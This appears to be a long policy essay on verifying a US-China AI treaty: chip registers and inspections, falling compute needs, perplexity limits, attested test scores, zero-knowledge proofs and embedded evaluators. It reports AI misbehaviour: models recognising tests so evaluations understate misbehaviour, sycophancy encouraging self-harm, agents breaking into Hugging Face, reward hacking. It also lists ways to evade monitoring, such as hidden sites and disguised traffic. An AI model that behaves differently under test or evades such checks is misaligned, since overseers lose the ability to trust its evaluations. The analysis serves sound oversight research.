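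Inspecting chips looked manageable in 2023. Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ operations across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as the leading chip of the time, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. Shavit also warned that several companies might each lend a few chips to a shared training run. The verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock, as this estimate does.

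Sampling the declared chips cannot reveal chips that a state has left off its list. To detect those, inspectors need a register that tracks every chip from the factory to its destruction, so that they can compare what makers sold with what owners declare. Genuine chip failures make the comparison harder. If 1 per cent of the 3.2 million chips failed each year, 32,000 would leave the register, as many as the forbidden run needs, so inspectors would have to see the failed chips as well as the working ones. Shavit noted that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate. A state that makes its own chips could also leave some off the register, and the United States and China are in dispute over chip tracking.

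### What is ready

Baker and colleagues used the literature and 18 expert interviews to sort the available methods into six largely independent layers. The three technical layers are security features inside the chip, taps on the network that connects chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement. The table adds registers and satellites to their layers.

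| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips each owner has | Feasible for new chips; older ones are hard to trace | Unreported production or resale |
| Satellite images, electricity records | Location and rough size of large sites | Available now | Small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Nearly ready, with precedents | Few, loyal accomplices |
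| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Nearly ready, with precedents | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | In use now | Secrecy; other states cannot check the evidence |
| On-chip logging and attestation | Which programs the chips ran | Basic versions common; versions that resist a state need research | Tampering, hidden flaws |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Needs design and testing | Disguised traffic |
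| Power sensors with partial re-runs | Whether declared jobs account for all the work done | Unsolved technical problems | Code or data that fools the re-run |

Governments could use some methods immediately, but nobody can estimate well how effective those methods are. Technical methods could give much firmer answers, and on-chip features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around them until research advances substantially. Engineers could fit some versions of taps and sensors to chips already in service. Harack and colleagues, the Oxford group, also put little weight on what one state can learn by itself about a computer's work, so verification would depend mostly on cooperative methods. In the newest survey, Shih and colleagues divide the field into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They judge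 that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical ones acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as work with officials and companies.

Several weak layers of verification can work well together. If each of the six layers caught a violation 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would miss it only 12 per cent of the time. A hidden data centre would be harder to catch. Network taps and power meters only monitor the chips they are attached to, so finding the site would depend mainly on the three layers that rely on people, which at the same rate would all miss it 34 per cent of the time. Even that figure is optimistic, because a small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

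In the sensor method, inspectors would use power readings to estimate how much work a cluster had done, then compare the estimate with the work in its declared jobs. If the declared jobs accounted for less work than the estimate, that would suggest a secret job. But Larsen and Dean, who propose logging and auditing all of a company's computing, think that even a robust audit would leave an error of about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that error equals the work of 60,000 chips, nearly twice what the 10²⁶ run needs. Such an audit could show whether a company had moved a fifth of its computing from research to customers, but it might easily miss a single forbidden run.

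### The same model with fewer chips

All these estimates depend on a dangerous model needing a great many chips, and that number keeps falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical framework that puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing. According to a summary of the same title by the research organisation Epoch AI, reaching the same capability takes around six times less computing each year.

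After two years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, a 36-fold reduction. The training run would need about 900 chips for 90 days instead of 32,000, and 1.3 megawatts instead of 45. Nobody would notice that load in an industrial district. Finding the run by sampling a stock of 3.2 million chips would take about 10,650 checks instead of 300. If its limit were lowered to match, Shavit's agency would need more than 8,000 inspectors instead of 232.

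The same rate gives a rough expiry date for any cap. If the smallest site that inspectors can reliably find has *F* chips and the forbidden run needs *N* today, the run becomes small enough to hide after

*t* = ln(*N*/*F*) / ln 6 years.

With *N* at 32,000, a Verifier who can find every site of 1,000 chips has a little under two years, and one who can find only sites of 10,000 has about eight months. Faster chips would shorten both periods. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about elevenfold in two years. This growth makes it easier to hide a small run inside a large, declared site.

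Shavit had a reply to part of this. He thought society would have most to fear from runs at the frontier, which would go on using enormous numbers of chips even when older capabilities took little computing to reach. In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence against that assumption. Most of the Claude models it released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure, adds a forecast from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Kaplan expects that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it put no limit on its internal research.

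California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models they regulate, as 机器之心 notes. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. That threshold would cover training runs that use about 3,200 chips for 90 days. But if the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold a year, models that take 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

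How much this weakens a treaty depends on which models are dangerous. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One of the plans it threatens would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that newer methods would cut this to 10²⁶, and that the model Anthropic has postponed to January will need 1.5 × 10²⁷. At the speeds used above, that last run would occupy about 480,000 chips for 90 days, which no country could hide.

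Nesov's numbers are guesses, but he is right that the statement leaves open how large a model must be to be dangerous enough to ban. Inspectors can still see the training runs if only the very largest models are that dangerous. But if the models that companies already sell are dangerous, the limit on computing would have to be so low that inspectors would find violations only by luck. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

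### Limiting perplexity instead

If the same amount of computing trains a more capable model every year, a limit on computing loosens unless somebody keeps lowering it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare the perplexity of their models, a measure closer to the result of training, and use it in shared safety standards. Each developer would adopt limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

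Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model sees a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th token that actually appeared, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower values, so a limit on capability would forbid going below a certain number.

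Measuring pretraining loss has advantages over counting operations as a way to track progress. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the training run is no larger, so the measure captures efficiency gains. It also gives an early warning, since developers can measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the figures OpenAI released for 13 models, which the company had tested on its own code that it kept out of training. The paper found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, which nobody could have inferred from the number of chips.

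Anthropic replied with its own figures in an article by Jared Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the most basic being that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's figures, which 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

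Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer can make a model's loss look worse by changing the last steps of pretraining or the format of the test text, without making the finished product worse for customers. To make the model do badly on benchmarks of real tasks, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to an auditor.

Kaplan also worries that developers who could not improve pretraining under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He offers preliminary evidence that larger pretrained models are better behaved after the rest of their training. In automated audits of four Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, though he concedes that the largest was also the most likely to recognise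 a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

Perplexity scores are also harder to use for a treaty than among companies that cooperate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and on the data it uses. Anthropic's strongest released model has a published loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761, but the two companies tested on different texts, so the gap does not show which is ahead. States would need a common test text that no developer had trained on, and a Verifier who could run each side's models on it. A state that has hidden a model will not submit it for testing, whereas chips leave evidence that a Verifier can follow from outside.

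### What a treaty could still count

Negotiators could keep a limit on the size of single training runs if they wrote a schedule for lowering it. If the limit fell sixfold each year, 10²⁶ operations would become about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, when it would already cover runs that modest server rooms could handle. A run-size threshold therefore makes more sense as a trigger for reports and tests than as a lasting ban. It is also an incomplete measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the stages of training add very different amounts of capability per operation, so two models with the same total can differ widely.

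The total number of chips in a country is a more robust measure than the size of a single training run. Inspectors can count chips without deciding where one run ends and the next begins, and a developer cannot evade the count by splitting a run into pieces. The total would matter even if single runs stayed small. According to 机器之心's account of his article, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A ceiling on chips would therefore slow the search for better algorithms as well as training runs, though developers would still get more out of each chip every year.

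Such a ceiling would also restrict many people who are not building frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. Hospitals and shops could use the rest, or a government could take it over for a secret project.

Negotiators could spare ordinary users by limiting what developers do with their chips. In Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would log every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data, and would publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, this share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent when a company slows down, with 51 per cent then going to customers. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside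 evaluators monitor such figures. The method avoids the problem of efficiency because a share of computing means the same thing however much an operation can achieve.

The method is weakest at classifying what computing is used for. A model that answers customers and a model that generates data for training its successor do much the same work on the same chips, and only the logs distinguish them. Larsen and Dean say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown without extra auditing. If their 6 per cent error means percentage points, a company that reported 20 per cent, as in their illustration, might be using 26 per cent.

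Counting chips looks like the best foundation for agreements between the United States and China, because it requires the least trust and inspectors could start soonest. Logs of what the chips do could be added as attestation improves, and would make it possible to raise the ceiling for ordinary uses. A Verifier cannot determine from chip counts or logs whether a particular model is dangerous. Finding that out requires examining the model itself, with the developer's help.

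## Checking a developer's claims about its model

A Verifier can learn a great deal about a model with the developer's help, but most of that information consists of claims the Verifier has to check. An agreement may require the developer to show that its promised safeguards are in place, in addition to an honest test of the model it releases.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms used to discuss this problem. AI companies had adopted ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. The paper's 59 contributors, including Bengio, wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely. "This model refused 98 per cent of the requests on this list" is such a claim, while "we develop AI responsibly" hardly qualifies. Some of the demand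 for such claims came from competition, since a developer might want to know whether its rivals follow best practice or cut corners to get ahead. The paper looked for methods of verification in institutions (outside audits, for example), software and hardware, and conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

### A signed score

A developer will not hand its weights to a rival, and a tester who hands over the questions invites the developer to train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a way around both problems. They use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Attestation, the same signed hardware statement that could vouch for logs on AI chips, connects the steps:

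1. The developer publishes a fingerprint (a hash) of the weights. The tester agrees on a test with the regulator and publishes the test's fingerprint.
2. The protected hardware starts from software that anyone can inspect, creates a new encryption key, and signs a statement that the key belongs to it.
3. The developer and the tester check that statement. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this hardware can open them, and the tester does the same with the questions and scoring code.
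4. The hardware decrypts both, computes their fingerprints, and runs the test in a closed compartment.
5. It releases one number, the score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the two fingerprints. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model on similar hardware, the hardware compares the fingerprint of the loaded model with the log and stops if they differ.

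An outsider who checks the signatures learns that a model with a certain fingerprint got a certain score on a certain test, and almost nothing else about the weights. Steps 1 to 5 show whether the test took place and what the result was. Step 6 shows whether customers are using the model that passed, as long as the developer serves it this way. Any adjustment after the test changes the fingerprint, and companies adjust their models often, so negotiators would have to decide how large a change requires a new test.

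Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud servers using an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The protection therefore multiplied the cost by 2.2, and most of the remaining gap arose because the prototype could not use graphics chips. A test of a million tokens would cost $58, but it would take more than six days at the prototype's speed. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

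Memory limits also meant that the test used a compressed copy of the model. The copy answered 51.4 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly. The uncompressed model, which ran on a graphics chip and could take in more text at once, scored 58.9 per cent. The hardware can sign a statement that the copy comes from the original, but the score measures only the copy. If an agreement banned models that scored above 55 per cent on a test of weapons knowledge, a gap of this size could let a banned model pass.

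As with logging on AI chips, everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the hardware it prefers. An American chip and a Chinese chip could then both sign the score, and a false result would require two rival manufacturers to cheat in the same direction. However, this weakens secrecy, because a flaw in either chip would expose the weights and the questions.

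### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof allows a developer's claims to be checked without involving the chip maker. It shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The developer first commits to the model's weights by publishing a fingerprint that it cannot change afterwards but can later open at chosen points. It then has to prove that the model's arithmetic is right.

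Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. To prove a claim that 2ⁿ terms add up to *v*, the developer treats the terms as values of a polynomial in *n* variables, each of which is 0 or 1. In the first round, it sums over every variable except the first and sends the Verifier the resulting short polynomial *p*. The Verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = *v*, picks a random number *r*, and asks for proof that the remaining sum, with the first variable set to *r*, equals *p*(*r*). Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end, the Verifier checks a single value against the commitment.

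A developer who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial at some point, and a false polynomial agrees with the true one at only a few values of *r*. If there are *n* rounds, the polynomials have degree *k* and the Verifier chooses among *F* numbers, the chance of escaping detection is at most *nk*/*F*. With 30 rounds, a degree of 2 and about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, that is roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. Extra random numbers mask the values the developer sends, so the Verifier learns nothing about the weights.

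The difficulty is the amount of computation a developer needs to prove its claims. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparing commitments. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves a reply came from the model the provider committed to. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, 2,000 tokens take 18 seconds. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Maverick uses a fraction of its weights for each token and the older estimate assumed a separate proof for every token.

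Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proving a reply with FlashProve at 70–95 times the cost of running the model. No company would pay that for every reply, and proving even a random 1 per cent would nearly double the bill. Safety tests are much smaller than a company's daily traffic, and FlashProve could prove a million tokens of a test in two and a half hours on one chip. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify that companies are respecting limits on the pace of development.

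*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs designed for audits. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so it cannot tune the model to them, and then proves the model's score on those passages. For a model of 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. A thousand passages would take one chip about 36 hours. The score can be the model's perplexity, which would remove one obstacle to a treaty limit on that measure, because a Verifier would no longer have to run the rival's model. But the auditor has to know the model's architecture, and the leading companies keep theirs secret.

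Checks that need less computation have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in a calculation and then reveals only those along one path through the network. For a model of 7 billion weights, the commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. But checking one path can miss changes elsewhere, and the developer has to reveal the weights along that path.

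| Prototype | What it shows | Largest model | Cost | What the Verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Score on an agreed test | 8 billion weights, compressed | About 48 times a test on a graphics chip | The chip maker |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, March 2026 | Part of the calculation behind an answer | 7 billion weights | Milliseconds, and some revealed weights | Cryptography, and that the sample is telling |
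| Liang and colleagues, October 2026 | Score on passages the auditor picks late | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per 512 tokens, main operations only | Cryptography |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | A reply came from the committed model | 400 billion weights | 70–95 times the cost of the reply | Cryptography |

Proofs about training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. Shavit's training transcripts will therefore need a less computationally demanding method of checking for years. Signed scores and zero-knowledge proofs also both rely on cryptography, in which AI is now finding weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with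 Claude* that its model had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures.

### What a true score leaves out

A signature or proof does not make a test a good measure of danger, and the science of testing is weak. Singapore AISI points out that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. In April 2025, OpenAI's own tests did not detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it sometimes encouraged self-harm.

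Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes a developer's claims harder to check. The strongest case in the 2026 Singapore Consensus concerns Claude 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, found that the model often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. This is good evidence about the state of testing because Apollo was discounting its own work. It does not show that Claude behaved worse when it thought nobody was watching. Apollo also could not count any suspicions that the model didn't write down.

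A little arithmetic shows how far a true score can mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of ordinary cases, recognises a share *a* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. A test will then measure a rate of

*p*(1 − *a*).

If a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time, but recognises 98 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts would find about one failure instead of 50, and the hardware would still correctly sign the result.

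Privacy protection could also hide the warning signs. Apollo found the problem by reading Claude's reasoning, but the hardware in Schnabl and colleagues' scheme releases only one number. Negotiators could ask for a second number that counts the model's remarks about being tested, although a model could learn to leave such remarks out of its reasoning.

Singapore AISI recommends research on "double-blind" testing, in which the tester cannot see the weights and the developer does not know which tests the tester runs. This would stop developers from training on the questions, but a model might still recognise a test by its style. Testers could also try removing the cues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour during the test. Singapore AISI says it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed test, so the problem may be manageable. For now, a treaty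 that set a pass mark would rely on a measurement that its own experts distrust.

### Assessors inside the company

The claim that safeguards are in place is the hardest to verify by machine, because safeguards depend largely on people. Hardware could sign a statement that a filter for dangerous requests is running, but whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, and whether anyone acts on an alarm, depends on how the staff work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason for placing assessors inside companies. Another reason is that outside testers used to receive the finished model shortly before release, whereas the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

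METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

Anthropic went further in the autumn, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also set conditions for evaluators, who should own no shares in the company. Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without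 a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to remove confidential information.

The first results appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version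 of the risk report and much other unpublished data, without which an outsider could hardly have made that judgement.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows what kind of evidence is missing but cannot evaluate it, and must take much of the assessment on trust.

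In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before these reports appeared, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, for three reasons: METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself acknowledges, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. In the November review, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold, which weakens the charge of dependence. The charge about authority is harder to answer, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

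OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

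Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

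The accord is voluntary, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any American state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A legal duty answers Gyges's objection about authority, because a company cannot cancel it when it dislikes the findings. But the requirement starts more than a year from now, and the threshold that METR worried about in November concerned models that already existed in July.

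### What a foreign government could rely on

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At the first of their four levels, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information the company provides. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about something important only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. This admission carries weight because some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce and so have reason to speak well of audits.

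The lower levels are often enough for a domestic regulator, but a foreign government needs the fourth level or evidence it can check for itself, because the company and its host state might collude.

Even friendly states have not received such evidence. In November 2026 the chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic probably would not show the Chinese government more than it showed the British committee.

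A zero-knowledge proof would give Beijing firmer evidence. Its experts could choose the test questions after the developer had committed to the weights, and check the proof on their own computers without trusting METR, Anthropic or an American chip. But they would know only the score of one model that the developer had chosen to declare. They would still need their own people on site to learn whether the developer's filters are running, whether anyone responds to the alarms, or whether the company has a stronger model that it has not mentioned.

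## Whether the United States and China would accept inspection

Foreign experts who spent weeks inside a leading AI laboratory would learn whether its safeguards work. They would also learn how it trains its models, which is what each country most wants to keep from the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains why states sign so few agreements to limit weapons. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain it, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere. States refuse that access because inspectors would also learn secrets that have nothing to do with compliance.

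### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. The rival can pay the state up to *S* for staying honest, because a deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race. A cheat loses this reward if the rival detects the programme or if the finished weapon gives it away. But the weapon would leave the cheat better off, by an amount *G*, than punishment would. If the attempt itself costs next to nothing, honesty pays when

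(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period and the weapon is worth five times the reward. The rival then needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent and nothing else changes, the rival needs 71 per cent. This increase matters for AI because the computing needed for a given capability falls every year, which makes a secret project easier to finish.

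Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because better access shows the rival things it could use in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state refuses access. If that point comes at 60 per cent detection, a deal is possible in the first example between 44 and 60 per cent. No deal is possible in the second example, although both states would be better off with one. If inspection exposed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

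Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and a security office that concealed weapons work and protected his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a blocked inspection as a breach of an AI agreement, which could repeat that mistake.

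In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to limit what inspections would reveal. The United States first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might see its stealth technology. It later proposed access to a single missile plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Podvig and Woolf stress that better relations also helped. A state that feels less threatened by its rival has less reason to fear exposing its secrets.

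The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military build-up over two centuries, so the pattern is unlikely to be a rare exception. But they judge the danger of exposure largely from what officials wrote at the time, and officials who disliked a treaty had reason to exaggerate the threat from spies.

### What inspectors would see in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman think inspectors can police the production of nuclear fuel more easily than the building of bombs, because fuel production takes place slowly at a few large sites. A large training run is similar in this way. Secrets are harder to protect in the AI case, though, because an inspector could copy a model's weights.

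A data centre may also hold other people's secrets, as Daley warned. The companies that run America's largest data centres sell computing to the Pentagon as well as to shops and research laboratories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb costly competition over a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses.

Inspectors would also learn where the power and cooling enter the building, which a saboteur needs to know. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. A government that expected such attacks would have a reason to refuse inspection, as Iraq did, even if it were keeping its promises. Deterrence by sabotage could therefore make inspections harder to agree on, although Hendrycks and colleagues hope for both inspections and deterrence.

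The two countries would also gain and lose different things from inspection. In the Cold War the United States favoured inspection partly because it thought its own openness already gave the Soviet Union an advantage. The same asymmetry probably exists now, since American companies publish risk reports and face lawsuits, journalists and outside evaluators. Americans would therefore learn more from visiting Chinese laboratories than the Chinese would from visiting American ones. However, the strongest models are American, so American companies have more technical secrets to lose.

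Privacy-preserving methods, such as signed test scores and zero-knowledge proofs, could increase how much detection a state can safely allow. An article in Lawfare argues that they would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets. The American sensor served the same purpose for missiles. Harack and colleagues go further and suggest a data centre that both sides have verified and can use for such calculations. They expect severe political barriers for weapons and other sensitive uses.

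How much these methods help depends on the site.

| Site | What inspectors might expose | What privacy-preserving methods could do |
|---|---|---|
| Declared commercial data centre | Weights, training methods, customers' data | Hide most of it, if both sides trust the equipment |
| Data centre shared with government users | The same, and military or intelligence work | Hide the content of jobs, but perhaps not their size or timing |
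| Military data centre | Location, defences, readiness | Little, because the visit itself is the risk |
| Suspected hidden site | Whatever else is on the premises | Nothing until inspectors have found and entered it |

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar division. It provided comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, and Coe and Vaynman think a stricter deal might have been impossible. An AI agreement like this would open commercial data centres to inspection but exclude military ones. Each government would then worry that the other had moved a forbidden training run to a military base, and satellites could not show whether it had.

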